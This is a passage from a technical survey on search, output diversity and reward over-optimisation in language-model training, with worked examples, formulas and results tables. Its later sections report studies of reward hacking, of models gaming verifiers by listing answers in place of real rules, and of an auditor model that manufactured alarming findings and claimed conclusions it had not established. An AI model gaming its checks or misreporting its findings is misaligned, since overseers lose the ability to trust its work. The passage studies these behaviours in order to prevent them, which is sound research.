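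$$\alpha \le 1 - \frac{\log(1-\bar\theta)}{\log(1-\theta^*)}.$$

With $\bar\theta = 0.1$, $\theta^* = 0.3$ and 16 samples, the search can use up to 11 samples for exploration. If the policy uses the best approach 30 per cent of the time, 9 samples are enough to find it with 95 per cent confidence. If the policy uses it only 10 per cent of the time, finding it with the same confidence takes 29 samples, more than the 16 available. This assumes that the best approach can be identified once it is sampled.

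Choraria and colleagues tested this idea on 1,024 very hard mathematics problems. Their search generated 32 short openings and kept six that differed from one another. It used the rest of its budget either to branch from failed responses at uncertain tokens or to have the model criticise a failed response and try again. The table gives pass@16. Base models have had no training to follow instructions, and reasoning models have had reinforcement learning with a verifier.

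| Model | Independent samples | Branching | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, instruction-tuned | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B, reasoning | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron-3-30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
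| Nemotron-3-30B, post-trained | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

Depth helped all five models that had received further training but harmed two of the three base models. The base models' responses were also more varied than those of their instruction-tuned versions when measured directly with embeddings and word frequencies, although much of that variety came from incorrect responses.

The OLMo base model doesn't fit the explanation. The results may partly reflect how much room each model had to improve. All five models that started below 86 per cent gained at least three points, while the three that started at 90 per cent or above gained almost nothing or got worse. But limited room to improve can't explain losses of up to 26 points. The large gain for the post-trained Nemotron model is misleading, because many of its independent samples ran out of tokens before finishing.

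In a small training experiment, independent samples also gave better results than the branching search. A Qwen3-1.7B base model scored 16 per cent on 128 test problems after training on responses from the search, and 27 per cent after training on independent samples. The post-trained version scored 59 per cent with the search responses and 61 per cent with the independent samples. However, the researchers had not tuned the search for training.

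### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another way to preserve variety is to change the goal of training. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, so without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, the ideal policy always generates the highest-scoring response. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is instead trained to generate each response with a probability proportional to its reward. If three solutions have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, it should generate them 50, 44 and 6 per cent of the time.

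Younsi, Abubaker and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Diverse LLM Mathematical Reasoning via Automated PRM-Guided GFlowNets*, applied this method to whole reasoning steps. They used Monte Carlo tree search to generate labels for a process reward model, then multiplied its step scores to get the reward for a solution. On the hardest MATH problems, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 14.5 to 17.1 per cent, compared with 15.3 per cent for PPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the GFlowNet's lead over PPO was only 0.2 points.

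The evidence for greater variety is weak. The average similarity between reasoning steps was 0.78 after GFlowNet training, 0.80 before it and 0.82 after PPO. The differences are small, and they come from an embedding measure, a kind that Lee and colleagues found unreliable for telling methods apart. Sampling texts in proportion to reward also doesn't balance methods. If one method can be worded in 100 ways and another in only one, and all 101 texts earn the same reward, the first method gets 99 per cent of the samples.

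### Paying for variety as well as score

A selection rule can also reward variety directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced DARLING, which multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. A trained classifier decides which ones differ. The policy then learns from each product minus the group's average. Here is how the rule would treat four notes to the landlord:

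| Request in the note | Quality | Share that differ | Product | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a plumber | 0.90 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Send a plumber, reworded | 0.85 | 2/3 | 0.57 | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| Let me hire one and deduct the cost | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| Let me replace the tap myself | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.16 | −0.02 |

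The rule makes the third note more likely and the best one slightly less likely, because another note contains the same request. In a single update, the rule therefore trades quality for variety.

Li and colleagues found little sign of this drawback over a whole training run. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts, with eight independent responses to each. DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the table includes a version of GRPO with only that change.

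| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Distinct responses on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

More than half of DARLING's gain over GRPO on AlpacaEval came from removing the division, but almost all of the extra variety came from the diversity term. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING won 31.1 per cent of comparisons and GRPO won 33.9 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. In mathematics, DARLING raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 23.4 to 26.9 per cent and its pass@128 from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent.

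The gain in pass@128 is stronger evidence of useful variety than the gain on NoveltyBench, because pass@128 is scored against known answers. The classifier used in training learned from the same human labels as the one behind NoveltyBench, so a policy that exploited the first might also exploit the second. Lee and colleagues saw such exploitation when they used a Qwen model to reward variety of method. The number of methods counted by the Qwen model fell by 18 per cent during training, while the number counted by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, fell by 38 per cent. Simpler measures are also easy to exploit. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences in mathematics, the policy often switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was.

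DivPO, an earlier method, builds preference pairs by choosing the most unusual high-quality response and rejecting the least unusual lower-quality one. It produced 4.34 distinct responses on NoveltyBench but scored only 43.5 per cent on AlpacaEval, below GRPO. Part of that gap may come from DivPO's use of DPO instead of online reinforcement learning.

A developer could apply similar rules to a search tree by grouping its leaves by method and keeping the best leaf in each group. This works only if the tree contains several methods. Prompting the policy for different approaches, as Dokmeci and colleagues did, is a simple way to add them before pruning starts.

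## When searching harder for reward makes responses worse

*Over-optimisation* means selecting so strongly for proxy reward that true quality stops improving or gets worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Many papers call it reward hacking.

Khalaf and colleagues define a *hacking threshold* for selection methods with one adjustable setting, such as the N in best-of-N. The threshold is the value of that setting beyond which true quality falls even though proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. It is hard to find because developers usually see only the proxy reward, which rises on both sides of the threshold.

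### When selection only disappoints

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The highest-scoring of 100 responses is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected score is 3.55, but its expected quality is 1.77.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality and error both average zero, a response with score $s$ has an expected quality of

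$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

The two variances are equal here, so half of the apparent gain is error. Selection has still done no harm, because the chosen response is 1.77 standard deviations better than an average one, and the best of 1,000 would be better still, at 2.29. The developer just gets a smaller improvement than the scores suggested, like an auction winner who bid the most because they overestimated what the item was worth.

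### What turns disappointment into harm

Selection does harm when responses with extremely high scores are worse than those with moderately high scores. Whether this happens depends on the largest errors in the scores. Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct, and each response's score is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, plus a random error. The table shows how likely a response is to be correct, given its score, for four kinds of error.

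| Error | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 if correct and 2 if wrong | 67% | 2% | under 0.1% |

To reach the same score as a correct response, a wrong response needs an error one point larger. With normal errors, that extra point becomes less and less likely as the score rises, so a very high score is strong evidence of correctness. With Laplace errors, the extra point is equally unlikely at every high score. Student's t has heavy tails, so huge errors are fairly common and one extra point makes little difference. In the last row, the scores of wrong responses vary more, so almost all the extreme scores belong to them.

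*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general proof of how reward-model errors affect best-of-N when true quality has an upper and a lower limit. If the errors are independent of quality, then as N grows, quality keeps improving with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually returns to the policy's average with heavy-tailed errors. If the errors are largest on poor responses, best-of-N can do worse than choosing at random, even with normal errors.

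A reward model's bias toward rare kinds of responses can also do harm. Its training data contain few examples of them, so training does little to correct the bias. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may give ever higher scores to answers far longer than any it was trained on.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, illustrates this with a policy that has only five possible outputs:

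| Output | Probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is accurate for the three common outputs but greatly overrates the two rare ones. The formula for the best-of-N distribution gives these averages:

| N | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
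| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With 8 samples, selection returns the best output, C, more often than any other. With 100, it nearly always returns D or E, and average quality is slightly lower than with no selection.

Errors on common responses do harm with fewer samples. In Wahi's second example, the proxy instead gives a score of 0.90 to output A, which is worthless and makes up half of the policy's responses. True quality then falls from 0.31 with one sample to 0.18 with two and 0.05 with four.

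### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true quality. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then ran best-of-N with each proxy and scored the selected responses with the gold model. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the policy, the gain in gold reward followed

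$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaks at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, it returns to the policy's average at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples.

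Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. A larger policy gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Since independent normal error can't make quality fall, they attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

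Their experiment used models that are now very old, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tested each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they found the N that gave the highest gold reward. The gain at this peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

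This growth is very slow, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 41 per cent. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted far worse.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit in a simplified model where the quality of each response is an independent normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$. No selection rule can gain more than

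$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, selecting harder can't raise this limit. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of roughly $\log N - 1$, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The limit explains why gains run out, but not why quality falls afterwards. That takes a reward model that draws the wrong conclusions from its data.

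### Why good average accuracy is not enough

A reward model can have a small average error and still mislead best-of-N. Suppose it is exactly right except on one response in N, which it overrates by $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. Its mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{N}\big)^2 = \varepsilon^2,$$

whatever the value of N. Best-of-N has about a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one overrated response. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the overrating is 0.1 for N = 100 and 0.5 for N = 2,500, which is enough to beat many better responses.

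Huang and colleagues prove that losses of this size can occur. Their upper bound on the shortfall from an ideal policy combines a term that shrinks roughly as $1/N$, because more samples are more likely to include a good response, with a term that grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case shortfall is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.046 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, whereas a better selection rule can reduce it to order $\varepsilon$, or 0.01, when the policy covers good responses well.

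Average quality can change direction more than once as N grows, so developers who stop at the first decline may miss a later improvement. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that allows only four patterns for any bounded true quality: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The theorem is too strong. If quality is 1 for responses that rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles by score and for the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 for all others, average quality is 0.40 for a single sample, 0.60 for the best of 4, 0.07 for the best of 30 and 0.95 for the best of 3,000.

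Gui and colleagues prove a sound version. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at score rank $u$, where $u$ runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Best-of-N has an average quality of

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du,$$

and $V$ can't have more turns than $Q$. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, it is safe to stop at the first decline. The formula also shows why ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. They average over all the ranks, whereas 47 per cent of the responses chosen by best-of-64 come from the top 1 per cent of scores.

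### Testing the top of the score range

*Tail calibration* is the relationship between score and true quality among the highest-scoring responses. Gui and colleagues measure it as the average correctness of the top-scoring eighth of responses to each prompt, minus the average correctness of all responses to that prompt. If the result is negative, the top-scoring responses are worse on average than responses picked at random.

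They applied this test to public data with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 responses per prompt. The result was negative for 6 of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on these problems peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by N = 32. Three other models reduced accuracy from the second sample onwards, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. Over-optimisation was therefore rare at this scale but serious where it occurred. Programs are easy to check with tests, so developers often don't need to rely on a reward model for them.

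The way a reward model receives its input can also affect whether more search lowers accuracy. In another experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem from MATH and GSM8K. When the models received both question and answer, accuracy did not clearly decline for any combination of model and dataset. When Tulu-3 8B received only the answers to the MATH problems, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by N = 256. This condition also changed the chat format, which may have contributed to the decline.

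Tail calibration and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted about equally well where a limit on N would help. Unlike ranking accuracy, tail calibration also indicates which values of N are risky. But a test on 32 responses is unlikely to reveal a flaw that affects only one response in a thousand, because such a flaw makes little difference until N is close to a thousand.

### Why search is more exposed

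Search can apply far more selection pressure than best-of-N while generating the same amount of text. Suppose a response has ten steps, and at each step a search samples four continuations and keeps the highest-scoring one. It generates 40 steps in total, as many as best-of-4. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the bound for the search is ten times as high, at 6.4 nats. Best-of-N would need about 1,600 samples to reach the same bound.

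The search can also make a response up to $4^{10}$ (about a million) times as probable as it is under the policy, while best-of-4 can make it at most 4 times as probable. This lets the search find both rare good responses and rare mistakes in the reward model.

Suppose each of ten sentences in a note to a landlord is equally likely to be plain or flattering, and the scorer always scores flattery higher. An ordinary sample contains 5 flattering sentences on average, and the highest-scoring of 4 samples contains 6.6. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of 4 versions of each sentence averages 9.4. If the scorer rewarded something useful instead, such as clarity, the same figures would be a strong argument for search.

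Wahi gives an inequality that shows how much protection a small KL divergence provides. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width $W$, selection can increase the average overrating by at most

$$W\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

This bound is 0.56 times $W$ at 0.64 nats. At 6.4 nats it is 1.78 times $W$, which is uninformative because the increase can never exceed $W$.

A higher bound does not mean that search must do ten times as much damage, because KL divergence doesn't measure whether the distribution moves towards the reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N before quality peaked, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Search can still reach responses far rarer than any in the pool on which the developer tested the reward model. A reward model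 that is reliable for best-of-32 may never have been tested under optimisation pressure equivalent to best-of-1,600.

### How mistakes accumulate over steps

Search also depends on scores for unfinished responses, which tend to be less accurate than scores for finished ones. Joo and Klabjan analyse what happens when these scores contain random error. They call an unfinished response, or prefix, *viable* if some continuation reaches the correct answer. A greedy search, which keeps only the highest-scoring prefix, fails if a non-viable prefix outscores every viable one.

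Their theorem gives a minimum probability for this failure. Suppose there are $v$ viable and $n$ non-viable candidates, and the scorer's errors are independent and normal with the same standard deviation. Let $\gamma$ be the largest gap between the score of a viable candidate and that of a non-viable one before random error, measured in standard deviations of that error. The probability of failure at this step is at least

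$$\Phi(a)^v\,\big[1-\Phi(a+\gamma)^n\big]$$

for any number $a$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. The first factor is the chance that every viable candidate's error stays below a cutoff. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate has an error large enough to overcome the gap and pass that cutoff. Choosing the best $a$ gives the strongest bound.

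If only 2 of 16 candidates are viable, with the same gap of 2 standard deviations between every viable and non-viable candidate, the bound on failure is about 7 per cent. With 8 viable candidates, it is 0.3 per cent. The same scorer is therefore riskier with a weak policy, which produces few good candidates and many bad ones. If the risk is at least 7 per cent at each of ten steps, the search loses the correct path at least 52 per cent of the time.

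A wider beam makes the search less likely to lose every viable prefix. With a beam of four, that happens only if at least four non-viable prefixes outscore every viable one. But a scoring error that affects several candidates, such as overrating a familiar phrase, can still fill the beam with bad prefixes.

The theorem shows how small risks accumulate when the search can't recover. It does not show that search becomes worse than random choice. With independent normal errors and a constant gap, the highest-scoring candidate is still more likely to be viable than a random one, and adding candidates in the same proportions raises that probability.

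That last condition is strong. A reasoning model that writes "wait, that's wrong" can sometimes reach the correct answer from a bad prefix, which makes the prefix viable by Joo and Klabjan's definition. The theorem therefore applies best to policies that rarely correct themselves.

### Remedies when selecting responses

The simplest remedy is to limit N. Gui and colleagues chose a limit for each combination of reward model and task using half of the data, then tested it on the other half. For the six combinations with bad tail calibration, the limits raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points. A limit also saves computation, but choosing one requires responses of known quality, and the smaller sample can miss good responses that a larger one would contain.

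**Soft best-of-N** chooses one of the samples at random, giving higher-scoring ones a better chance. It selects response $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. With $\lambda = 1$, the four landlord notes, which score 1.5, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4, have chances of 50, 27, 15 and 7 per cent. With $\lambda = 3$, the highest-scoring note's chance rises to 84 per cent. A $\lambda$ of zero makes every sample equally likely, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N.

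Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. When best-of-N over-optimised, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen $\lambda$ reached the peak true reward without the later decline. In a separate simulation, the proxy was wrong only about the 5 per cent of responses it scored highest, and soft selection gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-N with around 50 or more samples.

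Choosing $\lambda$ requires a sample of responses with true-quality scores, and a poor choice brings the problem back. In Wahi's example with five outputs, weighting the policy's whole distribution in this way raised true quality to 0.67 at the best $\lambda$, but only to 0.40 at $\lambda = 20$. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a version based on score ranks gained 9.2 points on the six bad combinations, the same gain as limiting N.

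**Pessimism** limits how far selection can favour rare responses, on the assumption that the reward model is less reliable on them. Huang and colleagues introduced a rule that aims to return a response with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-c}{\beta}\right\}.$$

Here $\beta$ controls how cautious the rule is, and $c$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses that score below $c$ are never selected. The rule estimates $c$ from one batch of samples, then draws a second batch and accepts each response with a probability that depends on its score.

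For scores between 0 and 1, the pessimistic distribution makes no response more than $1 + 1/\beta$ times as probable as it is under the policy, or 21 times when $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose a worthless response has the highest possible score and occurs once in 10,000 attempts. If no other response ties with it, best-of-10,000 returns it about 63 per cent of the time, while the pessimistic distribution gives it a probability of at most 0.21 per cent.

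Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\beta$, true quality never falls below a set level, however large N is. On GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as they drew more samples, but it did not fall under the pessimistic rule. The best $\beta$ depends on the reward model's error and the policy's coverage, which developers usually don't know. The limit on rare responses also applies to good ones. If the policy writes an excellent proof once in 10,000 attempts, the rule will hardly ever return it, although finding such responses is a main reason to search. The guarantee also assumes independent samples, so it does not directly apply to the leaves of a search tree.

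**Ensembles** combine the scores of several reward models. In the example with standard normal quality and error, the highest-scoring of 100 responses had an expected quality of 1.77. Averaging the scores of four reward models with independent errors of the same size raises this to 2.24, close to the 2.51 of a perfect scorer. But reward models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, averaging four models raises expected quality to only 1.97, and adding more models can't raise it above 2.05.

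A cautious selector can also use the disagreement between reward models by ranking each response by its lowest score. Suppose one landlord note scores 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3 with three models and another scores 3.0, 0.9 and 0.6. The second has the higher average, but the selector chooses the first because its lowest score is higher. This makes it harder for a response to be selected by exploiting one model's mistake. It doesn't help with mistakes that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers, and Wahi warns that repeatedly optimising against the same models can expose these shared mistakes. Every extra model also adds computation, which matters most in a search that scores thousands of prefixes.

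**Maximin search** is Joo and Klabjan's rule for beam search, which penalises prefixes for resembling each other. It keeps the set of prefixes whose total quality would be highest in the worst case. With $K_{ij}$ as the similarity of prefixes $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1, it maximises

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}},$$

where both sums cover only the prefixes in the set, $s_i$ is a prefix's score, and $B$ reflects how large the scorer's errors might be. Suppose $B$ is 0.5 and the search has to keep two openings for the landlord note. Two almost identical flattering openings score 0.90 and 0.88, for a total of 1.78 and a penalty of 1.00, which leaves 0.78. Pairing the first with an unrelated opening that scores 0.70 gives a total of 1.60 and a penalty of 0.71, which leaves 0.89. The search therefore keeps the more varied pair.

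Joo and Klabjan compared this rule with ordinary methods using two small policies, four mathematics tests, and budgets of 16 and 64 responses. It came first or tied for first in 14 of the 16 settings and added 0.27 per cent to the running time with 16 responses. On the two larger tests, GSM8K and MATH, it beat ordinary guided beam search by an average of 1.9 points and best-of-N by 1.6. The paper overstates the average relative gain over guided beam search as 17 to 35 per cent, when its reported accuracies give 3 to 28 per cent.

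They also added random error to the scores on 100 MATH problems. When the error had a standard deviation of 1, accuracy fell in relative terms by 12.7 per cent for ordinary guided search and 1.4 per cent for maximin search. The sample is small, but the result suggests that keeping varied prefixes helps even when errors are random.

Maximin search reduces the risk that one mistake spreads through the whole beam, but it doesn't protect against mistakes when the developer picks a single response at the end. Every response is equally similar to itself, so each gets the same penalty and the developer ends up with the highest-scoring one. A developer who uses maximin search to build training data still needs a verifier, or one of the other remedies, to choose the final response.

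## What a model learns from reward-selected responses

Careful selection keeps many bad responses out of the training set, but the model still learns whatever the remaining responses have in common. If a reward model scores flattering responses slightly higher, the selected landlord notes will flatter more often than the policy's notes overall, and a policy trained on them will flatter more too.

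### How selection passes on a trait

Give each response a weight $w(y)$, which is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the policy. Let $T(y)$ be 1 for responses with a certain trait and 0 for the rest. Averaging over the policy's responses, the trait's frequency is $\mathbb{E}[T]$ before selection and $\mathbb{E}[wT]$ after it. Because the weights average 1, the difference is a covariance:

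$$\mathbb{E}[wT]-\mathbb{E}[T]=\mathrm{Cov}(w,T).$$

A trait becomes more common if the responses that have it carry above-average weight, and rarer if they carry below-average weight, whether or not the developer wants the trait.

Suppose 20 per cent of the policy's landlord notes are flattering, and the reward model prefers a flattering note to a plain one 70 per cent of the time. Under best-of-2, the selected note is flattering if both samples are, or if only one is and it wins. A frequency of $f$ therefore becomes

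$$f^2 + 2f(1-f)\times 0.7 = f + 0.4f(1-f),$$

which is 26.4 per cent for $f = 0.2$. The covariance gives the same increase. Flattering notes have an average weight of 1.32 and plain ones 0.92, and 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.32 − 0.92) is 0.064. If the policy learns to match the selected notes, and the reward model's preference stays at 70 per cent, three rounds raise flattery to 26, 34 and 43 per cent. After ten rounds it reaches 94 per cent.

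Drawing more samples speeds this up. If scores follow a normal distribution, a 70 per cent preference means that flattering notes score about 0.74 standard deviations higher on average. Best-of-16 then selects a flattering note 46 per cent of the time, so one round has more effect than three rounds of best-of-2.

A trait that doesn't affect the score can also spread if it tends to occur with one that raises the score. Suppose flattery has no effect on the score, but the reward model scores a long note above a short one 70 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of flattering notes are long, compared with 30 per cent of plain ones. One round of best-of-2 then raises the share of flattering notes from 20 to about 22 per cent.

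DPO can push a trait much further than imitation does. If notes differed only in being flattering or plain, a 70 per cent preference for flattery would correspond to a reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution of the DPO objective multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{8.5}$, roughly 4,800, which raises the share of flattering notes from 20 to 99.9 per cent. The target for supervised fine-tuning on the winners of the same pairs is only 26 per cent. Real DPO training stops well short of the exact solution, so how much flattery the model learns depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of steps.

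### What training adds to selection

The covariance describes the training set, and a trained model need not match its training set. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, has a second term for this:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[T]=\mathrm{Cov}(w,T)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta T].$$

In biology, $\Delta T$ is the difference in a trait between a parent and its offspring. Here the parent is a selected response, and the offspring is what the model writes after training on it. The covariance is the selection term, and the rest is the transmission term, which is zero if training reproduces the trait's frequency exactly.

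*PRICE-RL* applies this equation to reinforcement learning for designing biological sequences. It splits each update into a part that reweights sequences the policy already produces and a part that moves the policy towards new ones, and it uses the ratio between them as a warning sign of reward hacking. For language models, *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that reinforcement learning changed how often the model used each reasoning pattern, while the success rates of the patterns stayed fairly stable. This is what one would expect if training worked mostly by selection.

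Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several training pipelines. They aim to find the pressures that produce misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

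The covariance formula deals with an easier version of the same question. In best-of-N, all the selection pressure on the training set comes from one known rule, and a developer can measure it by comparing how often a trait occurs before and after selection. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes after every update, so the pressure on a trait also changes. An update based on one response also changes the probabilities of others, because all responses depend on the same network weights.

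Imitation and reinforcement learning also differ in how far they let a model move from its data. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied why reasoning models sometimes write strange or apparently nonsensical text before their answers. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards a model for passing a check, such as matching a known answer. Koller proves that RLVR permits unlimited drift in the model's language, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not. If the check covers only the answer, any wording that leads to the right answer earns full reward, but supervised fine-tuning penalises every token that the model makes less probable than it is in the data.

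In Koller's experiments, drift arose on new reasoning tasks, where the base model could not already produce the required behaviour. Fine-tuning on responses selected from the base model therefore offers some protection that reinforcement learning lacks. But in repeated self-training, each round's data come from the previous round's model, so small changes can accumulate.

### Traits that scorers favour

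Models seem to pick up response length from selected data. When Chan and colleagues trained a model by imitation on data from search, its plain win rate improved more than its length-controlled win rate, perhaps because the model learned to write longer answers as well as better ones.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model more elaborate ways to please a judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden unwanted behaviour. They first tried scoring each investigation on its own, based either on how concerning the findings looked or on whether the auditor found a behaviour planted in the model under investigation. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established.

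Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and filled half of each training batch with harmless targets. This worked much better. The auditor scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms and 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 on audit quality for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. They found that the harmless targets were necessary for keeping false alarms low. In covariance terms, an alarming report on a harmless target gets a low weight, so training no longer rewards alarmism in general.

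Best-of-N with the original judge would probably also favour alarming reports, but it could select only from those the policy already wrote. Reinforcement learning repeats sampling and updating thousands of times, so a tactic that was very rare at the start can become common. A single round of imitation cannot increase the tactic's frequency nearly as much.

A verifier can also reward unwanted traits. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studied tasks in which a model must work out a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR stopped looking for rules and listed the answer for each train instead, and the verifier accepted these lists. Rejection sampling with this verifier would keep both such lists and the real rules.

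Sometimes a verifier has no effect on a trait the developer cares about. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measured how much a model's reasoning affects its final answer and whether a reader could reach a clear answer from the reasoning alone. RLVR raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models without reliably improving either measure. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning beforehand could help, presumably because it gave the models examples of useful reasoning.

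### When a trait spreads beyond the task

Selecting only honest responses does not guarantee an honest model. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout generated responses under a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed the ones that hacked, and trained the model on the rest under a neutral prompt. The model cheated more after training. None of the final answers in the training set cheated, so selection alone should have reduced hacking, and the increase came from the transmission term.

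The likely cause is the reasoning that led to those honest answers. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. The model could learn to focus on tests from these traces even though each one led to an honest answer. But many traces contained nothing suspicious, so visible reasoning may not explain the whole effect.

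This experiment used imitation, and its procedure closely resembles some kinds of search. PRS can generate a response from a prompt that includes a draft and feedback, and DARWIN uses rewritten instructions. If a developer then trains the policy to give the same response to the original prompt alone, the policy may learn a disposition that the changed prompt encouraged. Prompting for "the note that will score highest" would be risky even if a filter later removed every bad note.

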